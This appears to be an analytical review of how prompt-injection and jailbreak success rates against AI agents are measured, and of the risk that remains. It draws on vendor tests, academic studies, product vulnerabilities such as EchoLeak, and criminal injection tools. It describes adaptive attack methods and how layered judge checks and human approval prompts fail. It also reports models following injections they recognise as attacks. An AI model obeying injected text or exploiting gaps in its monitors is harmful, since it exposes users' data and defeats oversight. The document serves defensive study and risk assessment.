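OpenAI also tested "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and work for long periods without supervision. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated e-mails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red kept rewriting one e-mail in response to the agent's behaviour. It made 2,638 attempts across 100 separate chains, and none succeeded.

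By the rule of three, zero successes in 16,600 independent attempts would put the true rate below 0.02%. But the attempts weren't independent. All the attacks had the same author, and an agent that has already flagged 50 suspicious e-mails in a run may be more likely to flag the next one. Counting runs instead gives an upper bound of about 3% for the chance that a run includes at least one success. For the chains, the upper bound is also about 3% for the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in around 26 tries.

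Human testers did find weaknesses in dots. OpenAI changed its rules on when the agent must ask for confirmation, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It continues to work on known vulnerabilities. OpenAI says the remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services. It gives no success rate for the human tests. The zeros therefore apply to GPT-Red's e-mails, not to every attack that OpenAI knows about.

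### Google DeepMind's groups of attacking agents

Google does not present the problem as solved either. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) calls it "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Kurakin and colleagues, who built the groups of cooperating attackers described earlier, all work at Google DeepMind, so their study tests their own company's model, Gemini, and three open-weight models from competitors. The results for Gemini were still unflattering.

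They report an attack resistance rate (ARR). ARR@150 is the share of scenarios in which none of the attacker's first 150 queries succeeded, so it equals 100% minus the ASR within 150 attempts. The attacker had eight teams of two agents, and each agent could make up to 20 queries, for a full budget of 320. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted in 87% of the 100 scenarios at 150 queries and in 66% at 320.

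These are shares of scenarios, not of attacks blocked. If each of the 66 failed searches used all 320 queries, the attackers made more than 21,000 queries to get 34 successes. That is a success rate of under 0.2% per query, close to the 0.21% that OpenAI reports for Astra. The two tests are too different to show that the models are equally secure, but a reader who saw only "34%" and "0.21%" would probably think that Argon was far weaker.

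The next table converts the results to ASRs. The columns show which model the attacking agents ran on.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
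| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

If any of the Flash models had been the attacker, no attacks on Argon would have succeeded. The strongest attacker's success rate against Argon rose from 13% to 34% as the query budget roughly doubled. It was still rising when the queries ran out, so a larger budget would probably have pushed it above 34%.

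The attackers also had a stronger set-up available. For these results, the team gave the agents a fixed library of strategies that had worked before. When the agents instead started with an empty library and added to it after each success, attackers running on Argon broke 95% of the scenarios for Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 queries, up from 66%. Kurakin and colleagues don't report this result with Argon as the target. A real attacker would learn from one victim to the next, so the 87% may be too generous.

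Other features of the test helped the attackers. The goals were usually harmless, and near misses earned partial credit, so the attackers could tell how close they were. Seeing the target's reasoning also helped. Attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8% of Argon's scenarios when they could read its reasoning and none when they couldn't.

The team also compared its attack with the one in Siren, the downloadable attack program, on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on. Siren's attack succeeded in 2 scenarios. The team's own attack, which used 25 queries per scenario, succeeded in 6. The difference could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the new attack is stronger.

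The study shows how much the set-up matters. In this comparison, attacks written by GLM-5.3 had an ASR of 7.5%. In the team's own scenarios, with the same attacking model and target, the ASR was 89%. Those scenarios allowed 150 queries instead of 25, used harmless goals instead of malicious ones, and had the external defences turned off. The study doesn't separate the effects of these three differences, so a Google customer can't tell from it how much the external defences contribute.

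### BrowseSafe++ and injections from real websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest outside test of commercial models as web-browsing agents. The team works at Perplexity, which runs its own browser agent, and at Purdue and Rutgers universities. Of the 38,675 injections in the test, 32,187 come from live web pages that Perplexity's agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team kept each injection word for word and rewrote the page around it to protect people's privacy.

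For the adaptive test, they drew 1,024 tasks and gave the attacker up to 64 attempts per task on each of seven models. The first attempt used the original injection. If it failed, one model examined what the agent had done and worked out why, and another rewrote the injection. The program kept an archive of past attempts sorted by strategy to keep the search from getting stuck on variations of one idea. It reset the simulated environment before every attempt and stopped once an attempt met the checker's predefined criteria for success.

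| Model | Original injection | Adapted, goal: change the answer | Adapted, goal: change files, messages or other data | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
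| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Results on the original injections poorly predicted which models would resist the adapted ones. Kimi K2 looked about as safe as GPT-5.5 and safer than Sonnet 5 on the original injections, but adapted injections succeeded against it more often than against any other model. With 1,024 tasks, the margin of error on the adapted rates is at most about 3 points, so sampling error does not explain the large gaps between Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and the rest for this attacker.

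The overall rates mostly reflect attacks on the agent's answer. The percentages in the table are consistent with 700 tasks of that kind and 291 in which the attacker wanted to change something. A slanted answer can do harm, but the column for changes to files, messages or other data is more relevant to an owner who mainly fears that an agent will delete files or send messages. Sonnet 5's rate is lower in that column, at 23 of 291 tasks.

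The choice of judge matters at least as much. In another part of the study, each model carried out tasks on pages with the original injections. GPT-5.4 judged that Sonnet 5 had followed the injection on at least 19.7% of pages, compared with the 2.05% that met the stricter definition of success in the adaptive test. The pages and set-ups were not identical, but a difference this large probably comes mostly from the definition.

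When asked in a separate test, Sonnet 5 correctly labelled those same 19.7% of pages as attacks. Across 15 models, about 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it could recognise. A model that is good at spotting injections can therefore still follow them while working on another task.

GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate of the 16 general models that Chen and colleagues tested as injection detectors, but it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. The team's own small detector, trained on pairs of pages that differ only in the injection, wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of them, depending on the page format.

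The seven targets in the adaptive test were somewhat older or cheaper models and did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. The team ran the agents in its own sandbox instead of the companies' browser products, so the rates do not reflect any protection those products add.

### Jailbreaks of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports jailbreak tests of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, run at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The models had no tools, so the success rates are poor evidence of how often a stranger could hijack an agent that runs on them.

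The test used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of attack. Five judge models from different companies reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed.

| Attack family | Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Tree search guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
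| PAP | One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L | Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

(The PAIR runs covered only part of the requests, and a different part for each model.)

Franco divides successes by attempts, but what counts as an attempt varies between rows. TAP had 7,826 attempts, one per request, and each was a whole tree search with many queries. H4RM3L had 46,956, because each of its six fixed disguises counted separately. If its 80 successes on Opus 4.8 were all on different requests, its rate per request would be 1.0% instead of 0.17%, and it would still be by far the weakest attack.

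The models also differ in how often they reply. Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the TAP and PAP attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76% and Fable 5 answered 56%. Among answered attempts, TAP's success rates were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, much closer together than in the table. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes largely from its higher refusal rate, though the requests it did answer may have been the milder ones. A model that doesn't reply has still stopped the attack, but it may also refuse legitimate requests, which Franco did not measure.

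Leaving out the unanswered attempts changes the persuasion rates little, to 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5%. So Fable 5.1 seems to be much easier to persuade than Fable 5. But Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, which may explain some of the difference. He argues that a better attacker should have raised the rates for all families about equally, but the rise was concentrated in persuasion. This isn't a strong argument, because persuasion depends on a single text with no second chance, so an attacker that writes better might gain most there.

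A real decline is more plausible because Anthropic found in its own tests that Mythos 5.1, released together with Fable 5.1, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the gap is due to the model.

The ranking also depends partly on the judges. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 when at least three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded, and slightly better when one or two were enough. One of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the apparent successes, while the others confirmed 58% to 67%.

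The three models failed on different subjects. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8 but on only about 1% with either Fable model. On child safety, TAP succeeded least often with Fable 5.1 (5.5%, compared with 10.2% for Fable 5 and 18.6% for Opus 4.8), but TAP and PAP together succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation with Fable 5.1.

### Whether newer models are harder to attack

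When the attacker and the scenarios stay the same, newer models mostly resist attacks better. In 2025 SecurityWeek reported that a TAP attack in an e-mail scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. In Anthropic's coding tests, the attack success rate fell to a fifth between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Against the same attacking agents, Gemini 3.7 Flash was clearly more robust than 3.6 Flash, but 3.8 Flash was no better than 3.7.

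Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate fell about 18-fold against GPT-Red but only about threefold against Gray Swan's attacks. Gray Swan's figures cover 15 attempts, but that doesn't explain the gap. If the attempts were independent, the figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold fall. Training against GPT-Red probably helps most against GPT-Red's own attacks, so the smaller fall is the better guide to how Astra would do against other people's attacks. Even that may be too favourable, because Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on and may have tested Sol without them.

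Fixed tests can also make progress look larger than it is. Suppose two models are equally secure, and each fails against a different random 10% of attacks. A test made only of attacks that beat the older model would show an ASR of 100% for the older model and about 10% for the newer one. OpenAI's static jailbreak test is similar, because its prompts came from programs instructed to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says low scores for the older models are expected for this reason. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the test's high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, so the gain isn't just memorisation, but the test can't measure its size.

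A fixed test stops being useful once the attack success rate on it nears zero. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost completely. Under 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's arena succeed against recent Gemini models, yet attackers running on Argon broke 90% or more of the scenarios for each of the three Flash models.

Stronger attackers have the opposite effect and can hide progress. In Kurakin and colleagues' results, each Gemini model also attacked itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 18% of scenarios within 150 queries, and Gemini 4 Argon in 13%. Testing each model with the best attacker available at the time would therefore show hardly any improvement. But when Argon attacks both models, the ASR falls from 69% against Flash to 13% against Argon.

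In Anthropic's system cards, Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero over 200 attempts in computer use, and three months later Opus 4.6 had 78.6%. Security is unlikely to have got that much worse in one release. Anthropic had said after the zero result that it would build stronger attacks, which probably explains most of the increase. Likewise, Gemini 2.5's improvement under TAP was real, but a search program built by Nasr and colleagues later broke undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario.

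Newer models are not always safer, however. Fable 5.1 is probably less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor. A newer model may also be smaller. In BrowseSafe++, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026, did no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February. In the Google DeepMind study, attacks succeeded against the open-weight models in nearly every scenario, though all of these models were recent and capable.

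### Attacks that work across models

An attacker can learn something about other models from a success on one. In BrowseSafe++, attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%). The adapted rates imply that this share would be only about 12% if each model's weak tasks were unrelated to the others'. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most robust model, on 314 tasks, and on nine in ten of those they also succeeded against the other six. Some tasks are evidently hard to defend whichever model runs the agent. For those tasks, switching to another company's model or having a second model repeat the task as a check would do little.

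The attacker adapted the injection to each model separately, so this doesn't show that the same text works on every model. Gray Swan's attacks are a better test of that. People wrote them in contests held up to April 2026, and there is still an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts will work on a model released in September.

Attack techniques seem to stay effective longer than exact wordings. Kurakin and colleagues filled their strategy library by attacking an older Gemini model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked itself, it broke 27% of scenarios with that library and 9% with an empty one that it couldn't add to. The library made almost no difference when Argon attacked the same target (66% with it, 65% with the empty one), presumably because Argon could work out equally good strategies by itself.

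## From residual success rate to residual risk in deployed systems

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed once testers have launched them. The harm a company should expect from its agents also depends on how often attackers reach them and how much damage each success does. An agent with a rate of 34% may never cause harm if it reads only its owner's notes, while a rate of 0.1% can be serious for an agent that reads strangers' e-mail all day and can move money.

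### Estimating compromises and their cost

The simplest model multiplies three numbers:

expected compromises = items read × share of items that are hostile × residual success rate per item

Suppose a company's agents read a million e-mails, web pages and documents a day, one item in 100,000 is hostile, and 1% of hostile items succeed. The agents then read 10 hostile items a day, which cause an average of 0.1 compromises a day, or about 36 a year.

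The expected loss is the number of compromises of each kind multiplied by the cost of one, summed over all kinds. If 35 of the 36 compromises only slant a summary, at a cost of $100 each, and one leaks a customer database, at a cost of $2 million, the leak accounts for almost the whole loss. Halving the residual rate would save about $1 million a year, while removing the agents' access to the database would save nearly $2 million.

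The risk is higher when attackers retry. Suppose the 10 hostile items come from 10 attackers with different targets, and each attacker sends 50 variants instead of one. If the attempts were independent, each attacker would have about a 40% chance of at least one success, and together they would compromise about four targets a day, or more than 1,400 a year. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

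Reusing a successful attack can matter even more. An attacker can practise on their own account until some text works half the time, then send it to everyone. If all 10 hostile items a day carried that text, they would cause about 1,800 compromises a year, even though attacks might still succeed only 1% of the time in laboratory tests of the defence. Some attacks work on several models, so the attacker may not need to practise on the same product.

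Reuse also makes the average misleading. Suppose all 3,650 hostile items in a year are copies of one text. The text has a 1% chance of working on every agent and otherwise works on none. The expected number of compromises is still about 36 a year, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 3,650.

Willison calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because attackers will look for the 1% that get through. That is fair if the attacker is persistent and a single leak would be a disaster. But the same filter would cut compromises by 99% if attackers only scattered crude text across the web and never revised it.

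### How much hostile text agents meet

The assumed share of one in 100,000 is close to a measured share. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. At that rate, agents that read a million random pages a day would meet about eight pages with injections.

The team also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Compliance was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. At a million pages a day, these rates imply between 6 and 32 successes a year with the structure preserved and up to about 235 without it.

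Most of those successes would be a nuisance rather than seriously harmful. The most common template asked the model for random numbers, and many others were meant to protect a site's content or detect bots. But the search probably missed the most dangerous pages, because it looked for 3,963 known phrases and a careful attacker can avoid them all. Random web pages are also a poor basis for estimating the risk from email, because attackers can choose whom to email.

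Google did a similar scan, published in April 2026, and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most were unsophisticated, and few tried to steal data. Google gives only the relative increase, so the underlying numbers may be small. The archive it scanned also leaves out most social media.

### Whether layers fail independently

A common response to a residual success rate is to add another layer of defence. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this multiplication rule and states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

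If both layers miss attacks at the same rate m, and φ is the correlation between their failures, the share of attacks that gets past both is m² + φm(1 − m). With m at 10% and φ at 0.43, that is 4.9%, nearly five times the rate for independent layers.

The value of 0.43 comes from an experiment in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks that examine an agent's proposed action before it runs. One check was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges. The experiment used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks were supposed to block.

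| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. The rules and one judge together are equivalent to about 2.1 independent layers, while the two judges together are equivalent to only about 1.3.

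A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by 20%, but caught nothing that got past any combination of three judges.

These results come from a fixed set of actions, and no attacker was trying to get past both checks. The rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in the part of the set that came from outside the project, and an attacker who knows the rules could deliberately evade them.

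Judges may share failures because they work alike or because some cases are hard for any check. Yang could not separate the two causes. Depending on the method, difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' correlation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points more strongly to difficulty. It tested jailbreak safeguards, including two detectors that read the same network at different depths. Those two detectors' failures had a correlation of 0.646, the highest of any pair, but this was only 0.026 above the level expected without a shared mechanism. If difficulty is the main cause, buying the second layer from another company won't help much.

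Layered defences can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) examined 38 failures on harmless tasks in an agent with four defences and attributed 30 of them to interactions between the defences. In one combination, an earlier defence removed information that a later one needed about where data came from. Restoring that information raised the share of harmless tasks completed from 5% to 35%, while the ASR stayed at zero.

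*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) tested layered defences on a tutoring chatbot, which is not an agent. It reports that 69.7% of attacks got past one text filter and 46.3% got past all four layers. Two independent filters, each as good as the first, would have let through about 49%, so the three extra layers together added about as much as one more such filter.

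### Vulnerabilities in products

Security researchers have found working attacks on many commercial agents. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses one that the research group Aim Labs discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and files. An outsider could send an e-mail that caused Copilot to leak confidential data without the user clicking anything. Copilot already had an injection classifier, a filter that removes some external links, and a browser policy against loading content from unapproved sites. The attacker needed only one route past all three, even though they were different kinds of defence.

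Coding agents have similar flaws. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* reported that a malicious project could leak a user's data once the user opened the project and messaged the Kiro agent.

Some attacks on agents do not involve prompt injection. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that a different browser extension could forge a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, including reading the user's Gmail. Claude's resistance to injections is irrelevant here because the task looks like a genuine request from the user. The success rates in Anthropic's system cards would not reflect this flaw.

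According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Anthropic acknowledged the two reports and closed them as resolved, but Manifold says the fix left the underlying weakness in place. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that Manifold still found both flaws in the version of 7 July. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack through malicious extensions that affected Claude's agent as well as agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

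Another team found that four of the seven AI browsers it tested could be tricked into handing over personal data, as Priyadarshini reported in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (2026). This is the share of products found vulnerable, not an attack success rate, and the other three browsers may have weaknesses that the team did not find.

### Criminal use and what incident records miss

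There is growing evidence of criminal interest but little evidence of damage. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a page with hidden instructions meant to get a scam past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

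Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes tools for sale on criminal forums that produce e-mails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can reach an agent before the user has accepted it.

Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and had not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale. It suggests that criminals have little reason to change while tricking people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described the evidence in those terms in November. An advertisement for a tool is not evidence that the tool works.

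Incident records can't supply the missing success rate because they rarely include failed attempts, so the total number of attempts is unknown. They also leave out successes that nobody noticed, and an injection that subtly slants a summary may leave nothing to notice. If a company has 36 compromises a year, notices one in ten and discloses a quarter of those, the public will hear of about one a year.

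The number of published flaws has a different bias, because researchers examine popular products more closely. A product with no known flaws may be secure, or researchers may not have examined it.

### The assessment of 100 production agents

In June 2026 news outlets reported that only 11% of production agents had passed a security assessment. The figure comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026). The assessment was based on public documents about the agents rather than attacks on them. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, which sets out the method, a series of AI models scored each agent from these documents, and people reviewed the results that the system flagged.

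Each agent gets up to 10 points for attack surface, the ways an attacker could reach it, and up to 15 for defences. The 11% are the agents that score at least 5 for attack surface and at least 7 for defences. Another 33% score at least 7 for defences but below 5 for attack surface. So 44% meet the threshold for defences, and the 11% excludes agents whose makers limited what could reach them.

The scores cover only default settings, and a defence that only the vendor has documented gets at most 2 of 3 points. An agent can therefore score badly because its maker discloses little or because its best protections are optional. The scores are useful to buyers, but they don't measure failure rates.

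Tech Times nevertheless ran the headline *AI Agents Fail Security Test: Only 11% Survive a Single Hostile Document* (2026). Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) is more careful, saying that nearly all the agents "carry the conditions" for such a takeover. These are the 98% that can read private data, read untrusted content and send data out, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three abilities counts towards the 98% however well its maker has defended it.

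Other findings also depend on the scoring. The ability to run tools explains 76% of the variation in the potential damage score, but that score consists largely of points for running code, reading files and using the network. The claim that isolating an agent cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6 also comes from the scoring, not from counting break-ins.

Adversa AI, an agent-security company with a commercial interest in the subject, leads the project with outside contributors, although Help Net Security calls the assessment independent. Even so, the published rules are detailed enough for a buyer to check any agent's score.

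### Official advice on the risk that remains

In the NCSC article on SQL injection, technical director David C tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can remove. He writes that a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use of a language model.

His main advice is to use safeguards outside the model to limit what the agent can do. An agent that reads text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but he warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases and against products marketed as able to "stop" injection. The article links its advice to a security standard from the European standards body ETSI.

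Neelou and colleagues also put restrictions first. They recommend giving the agent a separate, minimal identity for each task and controlling outgoing traffic, so that a hijacked agent can reach less and has fewer ways to send data out. In its account of its web scan, Google puts more emphasis on making the model more robust, through internal attack teams and rewards for outside researchers. In the simple model, Google's approach lowers the success rate, while the others mainly reduce the harm from each success. Reducing the harm is the safer choice when nobody knows how good future attackers will be.

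Monitoring can interrupt an attacker who needs several tries. David C recommends logging tool calls and investigating failed ones, which may be the early stages of an attack. Investigating failed calls won't reveal an attacker who practised elsewhere. An alert may also come too late. Neelou and colleagues judged that 38% of the agents they assessed complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond.

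Suppose the company in the worked example will accept one compromise a year. With 3,650 hostile items a year, it needs a residual success rate of at most 0.027%. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 11,000 independent attacks, all of which fail, and the result would hold only if real attackers are no better than the testers. Few companies could run such a test, which is another reason to limit the damage a successful attack can do instead.

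### Human approval

Many agents ask the user before doing something risky. Underhill recommends this for sensitive actions, but David C's article does not include it among its main steps.

The Claude for Chrome flaw is evidence for this. With the default settings, a forged click could start the task, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the user still had to approve the request before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, Claude read silently. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high with the default settings and critical in "Act without asking" mode.

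But approval helps only if the user can tell a bad request from a good one. Malwarebytes notes that a victim of the same flaw might see only a normal-looking permission prompt. Choi and colleagues found the same weakness in coding agents, whose approval requests repeated the attacker's false account. Approval also does nothing when no prompt appears, as with EchoLeak, which required no user action beyond ordinary use of Copilot.

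The volume of requests makes the task harder. If the agents in the worked example ask for approval once for every 100 items, users get 10,000 requests a day. Even if every attack that misleads an agent triggers a request, only one request in 100,000 would be malicious. With so few malicious requests, users could easily fall into the automatic approval that Narisetty and colleagues warn about.

Similarly, Adversa AI gives an approval system at most 1 of 3 points if the user can switch it off in one step or permanently exempt a type of command.

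Yang's experiment shows how much can depend on the human reviewer. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human instead of blocking them. If reviewers approved half of those, the judge's miss rate would rise by about 4 percentage points. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted such referrals as caught or missed. The study has no data on how often reviewers would have caught the dangerous actions referred to them.
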